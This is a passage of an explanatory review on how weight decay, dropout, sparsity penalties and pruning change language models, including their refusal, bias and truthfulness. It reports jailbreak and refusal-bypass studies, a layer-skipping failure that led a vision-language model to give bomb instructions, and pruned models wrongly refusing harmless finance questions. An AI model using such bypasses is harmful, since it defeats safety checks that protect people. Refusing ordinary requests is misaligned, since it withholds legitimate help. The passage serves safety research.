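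Where in the network this happens is the subject of a September 2026 paper by Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They studied the Pythia models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and counted a passage as memorised if the model could continue its first 32 tokens with exactly the next 32. They split each change in a passage's loss into the parts due to the passage itself, to other training text and to weight decay. For a small step, the part due to decay is roughly

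change in loss = −γλ × (gradient · weights)

where the gradient is that of the loss on the passage, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If making the weights larger would lower the loss on a passage, shrinking them raises it, and the model begins to forget.

The model learned memorised passages most strongly in the lower layers, and more in the MLPs than in attention. Training on other text and weight decay also did the most to undo this learning in the lower layers. Both mainly affected passages that appeared more than five times in the training data, which apparently needed the repetition to stay memorised. Both had much less effect on passages memorised from five or fewer appearances, because the other updates hardly affected the directions in which the model had stored them.

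The results from Eichin and colleagues do not show that decay generally spares rare text, because the study selected passages that the finished model could still recite. Its rare passages are therefore the few that survived. The study also used existing models, so it did not test the effect of higher decay. The erosion was weaker in larger models, and in the largest, decay slightly helped with memorised passages on average.

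The location of memorisation is also uncertain, because the weights whose removal stops a model reciting a passage need not be the ones that learned it. When the researchers set a tiny share of the most influential weights to zero, the Pythia-1B model could no longer recite the passages, while its loss on other text rose by less than 0.1. Most of these weights were in attention, not in the MLPs. In models of up to a billion parameters, disabling a single attention head could have the same effect. Possibly the MLPs hold much of the content, but recitation depends on an attention head to carry it forward.

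### When the training data repeat

Forgetting individual documents is more useful when the model is trained on the same ones many times. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text for multiple passes. At the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes made the validation loss rise, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

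Kim and colleagues then tuned the decay, learning rate and number of passes through the text together for each model size. The best decay was 0.8 for 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion, with 8 to 16 passes. Larger models now did better than smaller ones, as they normally do when text is plentiful. The lowest loss with the usual decay was 3.75. With tuned decay, the curve they fitted to their results gives a loss of about 3.47 at 1.4 billion parameters and extrapolates to 3.43 for a model of unlimited size.

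The same pattern appears in a milder form in larger models trained on more text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) trained 12.6-billion-parameter models on a total of 252 billion tokens, in one to ten passes through the data. The scores below are averages over many benchmarks.

| Passes through the data | Usual decay (0.0316) | Twice that | Three times that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
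| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

Doubling the weight decay was enough here, whereas Kim and colleagues needed thirty times the usual value, probably in large part because their model had much less text for its size. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model had one unique token for every seven parameters, so it could memorise its text far more easily than the 12.6-billion-parameter model, which had two unique tokens per parameter when trained for ten passes.

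The evidence on weight decay is mixed when models train on the data only once. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that billion-parameter models trained on a single pass through 96 billion tokens gained nothing from decay and learned faster without it. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that, on one pass, a decay of 1.0 gave a higher loss than 0.1 at every compute budget tested. However, Han and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model had a lower loss at 1.0. Different learning rates could explain some of this disagreement, because the learning rate affects how much a given λ shrinks the weights at each step.

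Poorly chosen weight decay can also distort comparisons between model types. Diffusion language models had appeared to learn more from repeated text than ordinary models. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained models of 257 million parameters repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. At a weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With much stronger decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42, so most of the apparent advantage came from giving both models too little regularisation.

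Even with scarce data, stronger weight decay is not always better. It did not help when Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. When they averaged the predictions of several models, the best results came from about half the decay that suited a single model. Each model could then overfit in its own way, and averaging cancelled some of the errors.

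### Dropout

Dropout is another old method for reducing overfitting. It temporarily disconnects random units, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, and Pythia models of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters with different amounts of dropout. After one pass through the data, models trained without dropout were better at predicting text, judging grammar, answering questions and recognising whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained with dropout only early on also did worse than those trained without it.

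Dropout also affected how easily the models could be edited. A method that changes a stored fact by adjusting weights worked better on models trained without dropout, while a method that changes internal activations worked equally well on both. This may be because dropout encourages a network to store the same fact in several places, so a small change to the weights misses some of the copies. If so, regularising a model to rely less on single parts would make later targeted changes harder.

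### An L1 penalty on activations

Weight decay and dropout leave most neurons at least slightly active. An L1 penalty on activations pushes many of them to exactly zero. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, added one to the training of models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters. Their MLPs are gated, as in most current models. Two matrices each compute a value for every neuron, one of the values passes through a ReLU, and the neuron's activation h is the product of the two. Whenever the ReLU gives zero, the neuron is off. The total loss is

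prediction loss + c × average of |h|

with the average taken over all layers, tokens and neurons.

On its own, this penalty can be lowered without switching off any neurons. Halving every activation and doubling the matrix that multiplies them halves the penalty but leaves the output unchanged. Ordinary weight decay, which Cetin and colleagues kept at 0.1, limits this by shrinking large weights, so the effect of c depends on the weight decay used with it.

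The model with 1.5 billion parameters has 5,632 neurons in each MLP. Seven multiple-choice tests gave the following averages:

| Activation function and penalty strength | Active neurons per token | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU, no penalty | 5,632 | 47.1% |
| ReLU, no penalty | 911 | 46.4% |
| ReLU, 0.00002 | 29 | 46.2% |
| ReLU, 0.00003 | not stated | 44.8% |

Most current models use SiLU, a smoother function than ReLU that almost never outputs exactly zero. Switching to ReLU alone turned off 84% of neurons. Adding the penalty of 0.00002 raised this to 99.5% and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, though perplexity rose by about 4%. The penalised model's accuracy was 0.9 points below the SiLU model's.

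Cetin and colleagues' detailed results show that accuracy falls by 1.5 points at a penalty strength of 0.00003, although they write that it hardly falls up to that strength. Guessing would score about 31% on these tests, so the loss is roughly a tenth of the model's margin over chance. There is only a narrow range between a penalty that hardly lowers accuracy and one that does harm.

The recommended penalty also left more than 30% of neurons permanently off. When the researchers added a little random noise to the weights of those neurons after each step, nearly all of them became useful again. The number of neurons active per token stayed at 29, and accuracy rose to 46.6%. Keeping activity sparse therefore did not require losing so many neurons.

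The number of active neurons varied widely between tokens around the average of 29. Fragments of web addresses, which usually have a predictable continuation, activated few neurons. Words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many, as did the first tokens of a text, where the model has little context. Because the penalty applies to the average, the model could learn to use fewer neurons on easy tokens and more on informative ones.

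Part of this sparsity exists without any penalty. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) set the smallest MLP activations in trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to zero until the models lost 1% of their performance. Larger models generally tolerated a higher share of zeros. This share also varied considerably between tasks, so an average score can hide greater damage to one of them.

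Elhage and colleagues expected that removing superposition with an L1 penalty would substantially reduce the performance of real models. The small drop in performance here does not refute that, because each of the 29 active neurons can still represent several concepts. Cetin and colleagues wanted faster models, and their 2-billion-parameter model processed text 20.5% faster. They did not test whether individual neurons became easier to interpret.

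### What a global setting can select

A simplified case shows when a penalty that ignores each weight's function can still favour one behaviour over another. Suppose the training text pushes a weight in one direction with average strength g per step, and the decay has strength λ. The weight stops growing when the push equals λ × weight, which happens at g/λ. If one behaviour's weight receives a push of 0.4 and another's receives 0.1, they settle at 4 and 1 with a decay of 0.1, and at 0.4 and 0.1 with a decay of 1.0. Stronger decay shrinks both weights, but the first is still four times the second.

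The result changes if the two behaviours appear in the data at different times. Suppose the training data stops including the second behaviour 30,000 steps before the end of training, with a constant learning rate of 0.0003. The weight behind that behaviour then keeps 41% of its value at a decay of 0.1, but only about 0.01% at 1.0. Stronger decay weakens the behaviour more because of when the model learned it, regardless of whether it is useful or harmful. Real networks are more complicated, because the gradient supporting a behaviour grows again when the model starts making mistakes, and decay can remove a weak product of two weights completely, but neither effect lets the experimenter choose which behaviour is weakened.

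Pretraining decay has an even less direct effect on traits such as refusal and sycophancy, because developers shape these largely through later training. Han and colleagues' results suggest that decay changes how readily a model learns from that training. A model that learns more from examples of safe answers may also learn more from examples of harmful ones, so the change could make a model either safer or less safe. A direct test would be to fine-tune their models on the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment and compare the rates of misalignment at each level of decay.

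## Removing layers or weights from finished models

Developers often shrink a finished model so that it runs on cheaper hardware or on a phone. They usually try to preserve its general performance without targeting any particular behaviour, so any change in refusal, bias or truthfulness is a side effect.

### Choosing which layers to delete

If a layer adds very little to the residual stream, the next layer receives almost the same vector with or without it. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used this to decide which layers to delete. They ran sample text through a model and compared the stream entering a block of layers (x) with the stream leaving it (y), using the angle between the two vectors at the last token:

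distance = (1/π) × arccos( (x · y) / (‖x‖ × ‖y‖) )

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. Suppose the stream enters as (3, 4). A block that adds (0.3, −0.1) turns it by about 3 degrees, a distance of 0.02, while one that adds (3, −2) turns it by about 35 degrees, a distance of 0.19. The method deletes the block that turns the stream less and connects that block's input directly to the layer after it. A common variant, Block Influence, scores each layer separately as one minus the cosine of the angle.

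Gromov and colleagues examined seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. In most of them, the deeper layers changed the residual stream least, except for the final layer, which changed it a great deal.

The score measures how much a layer changes the residual stream, but not how that change affects the output. A small change could still determine whether the model writes 12 or 13.

### What healing repairs

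After layers are deleted, the layer above the gap receives vectors unlike those it received in training. A short period of further training, called healing, lets the model adjust. Gromov and colleagues healed their models on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, training small added matrices and keeping the original weights fixed.

Accuracy on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then dropped suddenly to chance. This happened at 45 to 55% of layers removed in the Llama-2 models, about 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Healing moved these thresholds only slightly but had a much larger effect on the prediction loss. After healing, the loss rose slowly and steadily with the number of layers removed, even past the point where MMLU accuracy dropped to chance.

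Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting the deepest layers, except the last, without measuring similarity. These models did badly at first, but after healing they nearly matched the models pruned by similarity. The researchers concluded that healing repairs the mismatch at the cut and does not teach the model new knowledge.

The choice of layers may hardly matter for small cuts. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that deleting a random quarter of the layers was competitive after healing. The choice mattered much more when half the layers were deleted, with a normalised score of 42.2% for choosing layers by their measured effect on accuracy, 31.2% for choosing by similarity and 20.5% for choosing at random. If a model scores well after a small cut and healing, that is therefore weak evidence that the deleted layers did nothing.

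### What generated answers revealed

Gromov and colleagues found that deep layers that seemed redundant on MMLU mattered on other tests. Llama-2-70B's scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag fell as soon as they removed any layers. MMLU scores stayed flat even when the model had to write out its reasoning before answering. They took this as early evidence that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge, and that longer answers do not in themselves cause the drop in scores.

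Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, looked for the specific skills that models lose when layers are removed. They removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B, then fine-tuned it on answers written by the original model. The pruned model kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tasks but only 63% on tasks that required it to generate answers.

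Pruned models regained only part of their accuracy on maths problems, even when retrained on such problems. Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the weights of pruned models on the original models' solutions to GSM8K training problems, then tested them on new problems of the same kind. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to at most 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%, and Mistral-7B reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

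Researchers had previously blamed such failures on pruned models repeating themselves. Shrestha and colleagues tested this by removing one layer at a time. In Qwen and Llama, mathematics and coding scores sometimes collapsed while the text remained fluent. In Mistral, removing layer 24 made the model ramble after giving a valid answer, but its score held up.

They then tested arithmetic on its own with 200 prompts such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", scoring only the first token of the answer. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama sharply reduced its accuracy, even though it didn't have to write a long solution. Removing layer 23 of Qwen caused many more unbalanced parentheses in its code. Summaries were much less sensitive, probably because a summary can be slightly different and still be good, while a sum or a bracket has to be exact.

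Arithmetic losses also persisted after a much longer recovery run. The public model Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth was made by deleting half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, then training the remaining model on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. Shrestha and colleagues trained it further to recover lost ability, but it still scored far below the original's 58% on the simple arithmetic test and kept only about half of the original's GSM8K score. Its developers reported better results after additional training on mathematics, code and instructions, so such training may reverse the loss.

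### The order in which abilities fail

Dhoka and colleagues deleted the layers with the lowest Block Influence from four small instruction-tuned models, then measured six abilities in each. The table shows the share of each score that remained before healing, corrected for guessing.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers removed | 2 of 16 | 7 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 16 |
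| Function calling | 0% | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| Structured output | 6% | 4% | 21% | 49% |
| Knowledge | −5% | 24% | 68% | 9% |
| Balanced refusal score | 39% | 37% | 29% | 64% |
| Instruction following | 43% | 20% | 33% | 66% |

Structured output means producing data in a required format. The researchers chose each cut to cause severe but still measurable damage, so readers can compare the columns for order, but not for how robust the models are.

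Function calling and mathematics were among the worst-hit abilities in every model, keeping at most 7% of their scores. The order of the other abilities varied by model. The four orderings had an agreement score of 0.92 (1 is perfect) before the correction for guessing and 0.62 after it. Guessing raises the raw scores for knowledge and refusal in every model, which produced part of the apparent agreement.

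Some of the collapse was a loss of formatting. After pruning, only 6% of Llama's function calls and none of Qwen's were readable as calls, so the test could not show whether the models were still able to choose the right function.

Lighter cuts also reduced mathematical ability. After losing a single layer, Llama kept at least 75% of every other ability but only 35% of its mathematics score. Qwen had lost almost all of its mathematics and function-calling ability by the time four of its 28 layers were removed.

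### What healing restored

Dhoka and colleagues healed the models by training them on answers from each original model, split evenly among mathematics, function calls, structured output, instructions, safety and general text. Training on one million tokens restored function calling to between 54 and 97% of its original score, but mathematics to only between 15 and 38%. With 4.48 million tokens, mathematics reached between 29 and 58%.

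Longer healing could also undo some of the recovery. SmolLM2's function calling returned to 93% after one million tokens, then fell to 77%. Llama's structured output rose to 149% of its original score because healing taught the model a format it had previously handled poorly. Averaging this new skill with the other scores would hide how little mathematical ability had returned.

The results also depended on which weights the healing run trained. On Llama, training small matrices added throughout the model worked about as well as fully training the last three layers. On the other three models, it gave average retention 5 to 18 percentage points higher.

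Dhoka and colleagues also tested a planner that used 21 short trial runs to decide how much of each kind of data to include. It improved mathematical performance in two models when the researchers did not count the tokens used in the trials. Healing for longer on an even mixture, with the same number of extra tokens, worked as well or better. Mathematical ability recovers so slowly that slow progress looks the same as none in a short trial.

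### Refusal after layers are deleted

In the same four models, pruning reduced the refusal rate on unsafe prompts from 66–97% to 29–51%. The models also became worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones. The gap between their refusal rates on unsafe and harmless prompts, calculated from the balanced scores that Dhoka and colleagues report, shrank from 46 percentage points to 17 in Qwen, from 66 to about 25 in Llama, from 48 to 14 in SmolLM2 and from 70 to about 45 in OLMo.

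These figures do not show how much more harm the pruned models could do, because the scorer only checked for refusal phrases. A model that has lost most of its ability to write structured text may not refuse a harmful request but still be unable to give a useful answer.

Healing restored the original model's mistaken refusals of harmless prompts along with its refusals of unsafe ones. After healing on the original Qwen's answers, the pruned model refused 59% of harmless prompts at one million tokens and 52% at 4.48 million, close to the original's 51%. Healing on the planner's mixture for Qwen, which contained no safety data, removed most of this over-refusal but also many refusals of unsafe prompts. SmolLM2 showed the same trade-off, refusing 75% of unsafe and 21% of harmless prompts after the even mixture, and 43% of unsafe and 8% of harmless prompts after one of the planned mixtures.

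### Choosing single weights to remove

Pruning single weights is less abrupt than deleting layers. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest weights. A small weight can still matter if it multiplies a large input, so a method called Wanda also takes activations into account. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, give its score for the weight from input j to output i as

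score = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of that input's squared values over some sample text. A weight of 0.5 whose input has a norm of 1 scores 0.5, while a weight of 0.1 whose input has a norm of 20 scores 2. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.1 first, and Wanda would remove the 0.5. Wanda compares only weights that feed the same output, and removes the lowest-scoring share of each group. Another method, SparseGPT, also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each removal.

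The sample text affects which abilities survive pruning. *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods, reports that replacing the default text with mathematics and science problems substantially improved the reasoning of pruned models. Ordinary web text contains few refusals, so a score based on it may also undervalue the weights a model needs to refuse requests.

Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, tried to protect those weights. They modified a method that uses the current prompts to choose which columns of the weight matrices to skip while the model is running. Their version stores typical activations for harmful and benign prompts. If the current activations are closer to the harmful ones, it keeps the columns most active on harmful prompts.

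At a pruning ratio of 30%, Llama-2-7B's accuracy in deciding when to refuse was 0.741 with this protection. For ordinary pruning, the paper reports 0.575 in its text but 0.624 in its results table, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.858 with protection and 0.820 without. These scores count the unpruned model's decisions as correct, so they measure how closely the pruned model matches those decisions, including any wrong ones.

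A comparison with random column removal suggests that ordinary pruning does little to preserve refusal. Where protection helped most, the refusal rate was 0.57 with protection, 0.38 with ordinary pruning and 0.32 with random removal. Toxicity was a less useful measure. It fell at high pruning ratios, but Patel and colleagues caution that this may only reflect flatter, less coherent text.

### Why moderate pruning sometimes raises refusal

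Hasan and colleagues found the opposite effect. They used Wanda to remove 10, 20 or 30% of the attention weights from three seven-billion-parameter models, without healing. They then placed 225 harmful tasks inside ten jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, for example by asking the model to play a character with no rules.

Llama-2 Chat refused harmful requests more often after losing 10 or 20% of its attention weights, with an average increase of 8.5% across five categories of harm. At 30%, it refused less often than the original model. Vicuna 1.3 also improved at moderate levels of pruning, while Mistral hardly changed. Llama-2 Chat had received the most safety training of the three and was the most resistant before pruning.

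The scoring counted irrelevant and incorrect answers as successful jailbreaks, so gibberish did not pass as safe behaviour. The supporting tests provide weaker evidence. On another set of 5,720 harmful requests, refusals rose from 5,699 to 5,706, but the original model already refused so many that there was little room for improvement. An automated attack succeeded on four of ten requests against the original model, none against the version pruned by 30%, and four against the version pruned by 40%.

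Hasan and colleagues suggest that pruning acts as a regulariser and makes the model less distracted by the jailbreak's pretext. They argue that lost ability cannot explain the result, since most benchmark scores barely changed. However, GSM8K accuracy fell from 19.7% to 18.2% at 20% pruning and to 15.5% at 30%. A jailbreak works only if the model can follow an elaborate pretext, so a slight loss of that ability could raise refusal without improving the model's judgement of harm.

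Several differences could explain why these results differ from those of Dhoka and colleagues. Hasan and colleagues removed the least important attention weights, while Dhoka and colleagues removed entire layers, including their MLPs. Even in the weight-pruning experiment, the benefit reversed between 20 and 30% pruning. Hasan and colleagues also used jailbreaks to test whether models resisted a pretext, whereas Dhoka and colleagues used direct requests. Because the jailbreak test contained only harmful tasks, it could not show whether the pruned models also refused harmless tasks more often.

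Pruning meant to improve safety seems to work better on models that already have safety training. *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) reports that Llama-2 Chat resisted 91.6% of attacks after half its weights were removed, while Vicuna resisted only 6.3%. When Orgad and colleagues pruned weights linked to harmful output, refusal rose in models with alignment training and fell in models without it. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), which also targets unsafe output, reports a rise in refusal from 55.7% to 93.2%. These results show that removing selected weights can increase refusal, but they don't show what happens when a model is compressed without regard to its behaviour.

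The most likely explanation is that mild pruning can push a safety-trained model towards refusing when it is already close to refusing, while heavier cuts weaken the refusal itself. Confirming this would require applying both kinds of cut to one model and testing it on direct requests, jailbreaks and harmless prompts, which none of these studies did.

### Bias

Compression can also change how a model treats groups of people without changing its overall accuracy. Iofinova (2026), in *On the Utility and Effects of Efficiency in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied this in image classifiers that predict 40 attributes from photographs of celebrities. One measure was bias amplification, the extent to which a model exaggerates a correlation in the data. For example, if women are 90% of the people wearing earrings in the test photographs but 95% of the people the model labels as wearing earrings,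 the amplification is 0.05.

With careful training, the classifiers could lose 90 to 95% of their weights without a significant increase in bias. Removing more than 95% increased bias amplification but did not reduce accuracy, which was 90.4% for the full model and 91.1% with 99.5% of the weights removed. Over the same range, the share of uncertain predictions roughly doubled. Replacing the most uncertain 5% of predictions with human labels reduced the sparsest model's average amplification by 23%, which supports Iofinova's view that the added bias comes largely from borderline cases.

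Researchers pruned most of these classifiers gradually during training, though pruning an already trained model gave similar results. Iofinova does not claim that the findings extend beyond vision models. Language models rarely have close to 95% of their weights removed, so the thresholds are unlikely to apply to them.

Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence on language models in *Debias-SparseGPT*. They asked models questions such as who is likely to fail a driving test, Susie or Charles, where the only justified answer is "not stated". The table shows how often models chose that answer on two sets of questions after losing a quarter of their weights.

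| Model and test | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT | Debias-SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UnQover | 30.1% | 17.9% | 42.0% | 35.6% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BBQ | 76.4% | 69.1% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UnQover | 73.2% | 51.4% | 61.5% | 70.6% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBQ | 86.3% | 85.5% | 87.5% | 85.4% | 86.6% |

Magnitude pruning made the answers more biased on both UnQover and BBQ. The other standard methods had mixed effects. Wanda improved Llama's score by 12 percentage points on UnQover but worsened it by 8 on BBQ, so a study using only one of these tests could have found that Wanda reduced bias or that it increased bias, depending on the test.

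The last column shows results for a version of SparseGPT that Proskurina and colleagues developed to limit bias. SparseGPT is already designed to preserve each layer's outputs. The new version also takes pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, and penalises changes to the difference between their outputs. It scored better than SparseGPT in all four rows, with almost no increase in perplexity. Part of the gain could come from a general preference for "not stated", since a model that always gave that answer would score 100%.

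### Truthfulness and hallucination

Results on truthfulness also depend on the test. Hasan and colleagues found that Llama-2 Chat scored 45.6% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 45.0% after they removed 30% of its attention weights. A stable score on such questions does not show that a pruned model will summarise a document accurately.

*On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) examined this kind of reliability in biomedical tasks. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative MLPs, called experts, in each layer and uses only a few for each token, so developers can shrink it by deleting whole experts. The paper describes a factual error that appeared after only 25% of the experts were removed, while the model's measured usefulness was intact.

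At more extreme compression, the hallucination rate depended heavily on the sample text used to choose which experts to keep. On a test of summarising scientific papers, the rate was 0.358 when the sample mixed general and biomedical text, twice the 0.179 obtained with biomedical text alone. A broader sample can help preserve general abilities, but it leaves room for fewer of the experts that matter most in a specialist field.

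Pruning could also weaken lie detectors that read a model's internal activations, by removing the signals they use. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) addresses this by removing fewer weights from layers whose activations best separate true from false statements and contain unusually large values. It reports better detection of hallucinations and higher TruthfulQA scores in the pruned models. The tests covered only methods that remove scattered weights, so they do not show how removing whole layers affects these signals.

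### Keeping refusals when layers are skipped

Some systems save time by skipping the later layers of a network, which changes the vectors that the rest of the system receives. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Riverside studied this in models that accept both images and text. They skipped layers of the image encoder, which turns a picture into vectors for the language model, and left the language model whole.

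Bachu and colleagues paired harmless pictures with harmful written requests. LLaVA-1.5 refused to explain how to make a bomb when given the usual image vectors, but began to give instructions when the same request came with vectors from an earlier layer. They attribute the failure to image vectors unlike those the language model was trained on. Deleting a layer causes the same kind of mismatch.

They therefore retrained the language model with reinforcement learning while feeding it vectors from the earlier layers. A reward model scored each answer, and a KL penalty kept the language model close to its starting point. On three sets of harmful requests, the average share of harmful answers across exit layers fell from 64.6 to 38.0%, from 50.6 to 10.5%, and from 62.7 to 42.4%. Average accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures barely changed, from 48.7 to 48.2%. Accuracy depended much more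 on how many layers were skipped, at 74% for exits from the last third of the encoder and 25% for exits from the first third.

The university's announcement overstated the result. Bernstein (2025), in *UCR researchers fortify AI against rogue rewiring*, wrote that the retrained model "reliably refused" dangerous queries, but it still gave harmful answers around 40% of the time on two of the three test sets. The announcement also said the work protects models that lose internal layers in general. The experiments tested only the image encoder, so they do not show that the method would protect a text-only model with deleted layers.

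In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (November 2026) observe that refusal can depend on a small number of neurons. They gradually remove those neurons during fine-tuning while training the model to prefer safe answers, so that other parts have to take over. Across four models, this reduced the success of some attacks by up to 90% and made the models much more resistant to attackers who prune safety-related neurons. If refusal normally depends on few parts, ordinary compression could remove it by accident, and spreading it across more of the model might also protect against that.

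## Removing weights chosen for one behaviour

Compression methods score a model's weights by how much they matter to its outputs in general. Researchers can use a similar score to find and remove the weights that matter most to one behaviour, usually producing toxic text or answering harmful requests.

### Cutting links in GPT-2

In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) tried to make GPT-2 Small's text less toxic by cutting links between its attention heads and MLPs. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a researcher can remove one component's contribution from a later component's input and leave the others in place. GPT-2 Small has 11,611 such links, including those from its input and to its output.

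The researchers gave each link a number between 0 (cut) and 1 (intact), then adjusted the numbers to minimise

loss on ordinary text − 0.2 × loss on toxic text + λ × number of links cut

The search selected 12 links. Cutting them lowered the average toxicity of the model's responses to toxic prompts from 0.45 to 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the prompts that had produced the most toxic responses, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.57. The loss on ordinary text rose only from 4.26 to 4.28.

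Fine-tuning the whole model on the first two terms of the formula nearly eliminated toxic continuations, with an average score of 0.01. However, it made the model worse at predicting ordinary text after a toxic passage, raising the loss from 4.62 to 7.40. The 12 cuts left that loss at 4.62.

The cuts also barely raised the loss on toxic text, from 4.95 to 5.03, although the search had aimed to increase it. The model wrote toxic text less often but could still predict it almost as well as before. Later work tried to remove the ability to produce harmful text as well as the tendency to do so.

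### Scoring single weights

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed individual weights from three instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. A later revision dropped "unified" from the title.

The method starts with harmful requests and harmful answers to them. For each answer, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it. A weight's score is

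score = weight × gradient of the loss with respect to that weight

Setting a weight w to zero changes it by −w, so the loss changes by roughly −w × gradient, the negative of the score. Removing a weight with a negative score should therefore raise the loss and make the harmful answer less likely.

Many harmful answers also depend on weights that the model needs for everything else, such as those for grammar. Orgad and colleagues therefore computed a second score on harmless instructions. They ignored its sign, because any weight with a large influence on ordinary tasks is worth protecting. Here is how the two scores work for three invented weights:

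| Weight | Value | Gradient, harmful answer | Score, harmful answer | Size of score, harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.01 |
| B | 2 | −0.05 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.6 | +0.3 | 0.02 |

A and B both support the harmful answer, but B is important for harmless tasks, so the method removes only A. C has the largest score, but its positive sign means it works against the harmful answer and should stay. A score that ignored the sign would have ranked C first for removal.

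In a full model, the method selects the fraction q of weights that most support harmful answers, then excludes any that are also among the fraction p most important for harmless tasks. Orgad and colleagues computed the scores from 412 harmful requests and 412 harmless instructions. They used another 100 harmful requests to choose p and q, looking for values that nearly eliminated harmful answers with little loss of accuracy on factual questions. The final sets contained about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters. In a model with eight billion parameters, 0.0005% is 40,000 weights.

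### How far harmful answers fell

A pruned model might give fewer harmful answers only because it refuses more often, so Orgad and colleagues tested the models with refusal bypassed. Their lighter test bypasses refusal at the start of an answer, and their stricter test also disables refusal within the model. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 with the classifier described earlier, which gives high scores only to specific, relevant harmful information.

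In the stricter test, harm scores on the 100 requests used to choose the settings fell by 82% in Llama, 95% in the smaller Qwen model and 91% in the larger one. The chosen settings lowered accuracy on factual questions by at most five percentage points.

The method worked less well on 150 requests from a separate dataset covering malware, physical harm, privacy violations, adult content and hate speech. In the stricter test, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, so about half of the measured harm remained. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. The method clearly impaired harmful answers to new requests but did not come close to removing them from every model.

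Pruning had similarly uneven effects on other ways of getting past refusal. One attack that translates requests and adds a jailbreak prompt scored at least 0.15 on each original model and no more than 0.002 after pruning. Against an attack that uses very long prompts, pruning cut the harm score by more than 90% in the Qwen models but by only 44% in Llama. At one intermediate prompt length, the pruned Llama scored slightly higher than the original (0.25 compared with 0.22).

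### The cost to other abilities

General ability fell slightly. Accuracy on factual questions dropped from 0.68 to 0.64 in Llama and from 0.69 to 0.65 in the smaller Qwen model. On a set of reasoning tests, Llama dropped from 0.63 to 0.58 and Qwen from 0.66 to 0.62. Guessing would score about 0.38 on those tests, so Llama kept roughly 80% of its margin over chance and Qwen roughly 86%. Llama also lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

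Standard tests missed a larger side effect. Orgad and colleagues wrote harmless questions about personal finance, a subject where models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading.

| Model | Refused before pruning | Refused after | Apologised but answered, before | Apologised but answered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.3% | 70.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 1.4% | 0% | 73.0% |
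| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 45.9% |

Removing a tiny share of Llama's weights left its general scores high but made it almost useless for an ordinary topic close to the harmful ones, which is a serious failure of selectivity. The Qwen models usually still answered.

### Transfer between kinds of harm

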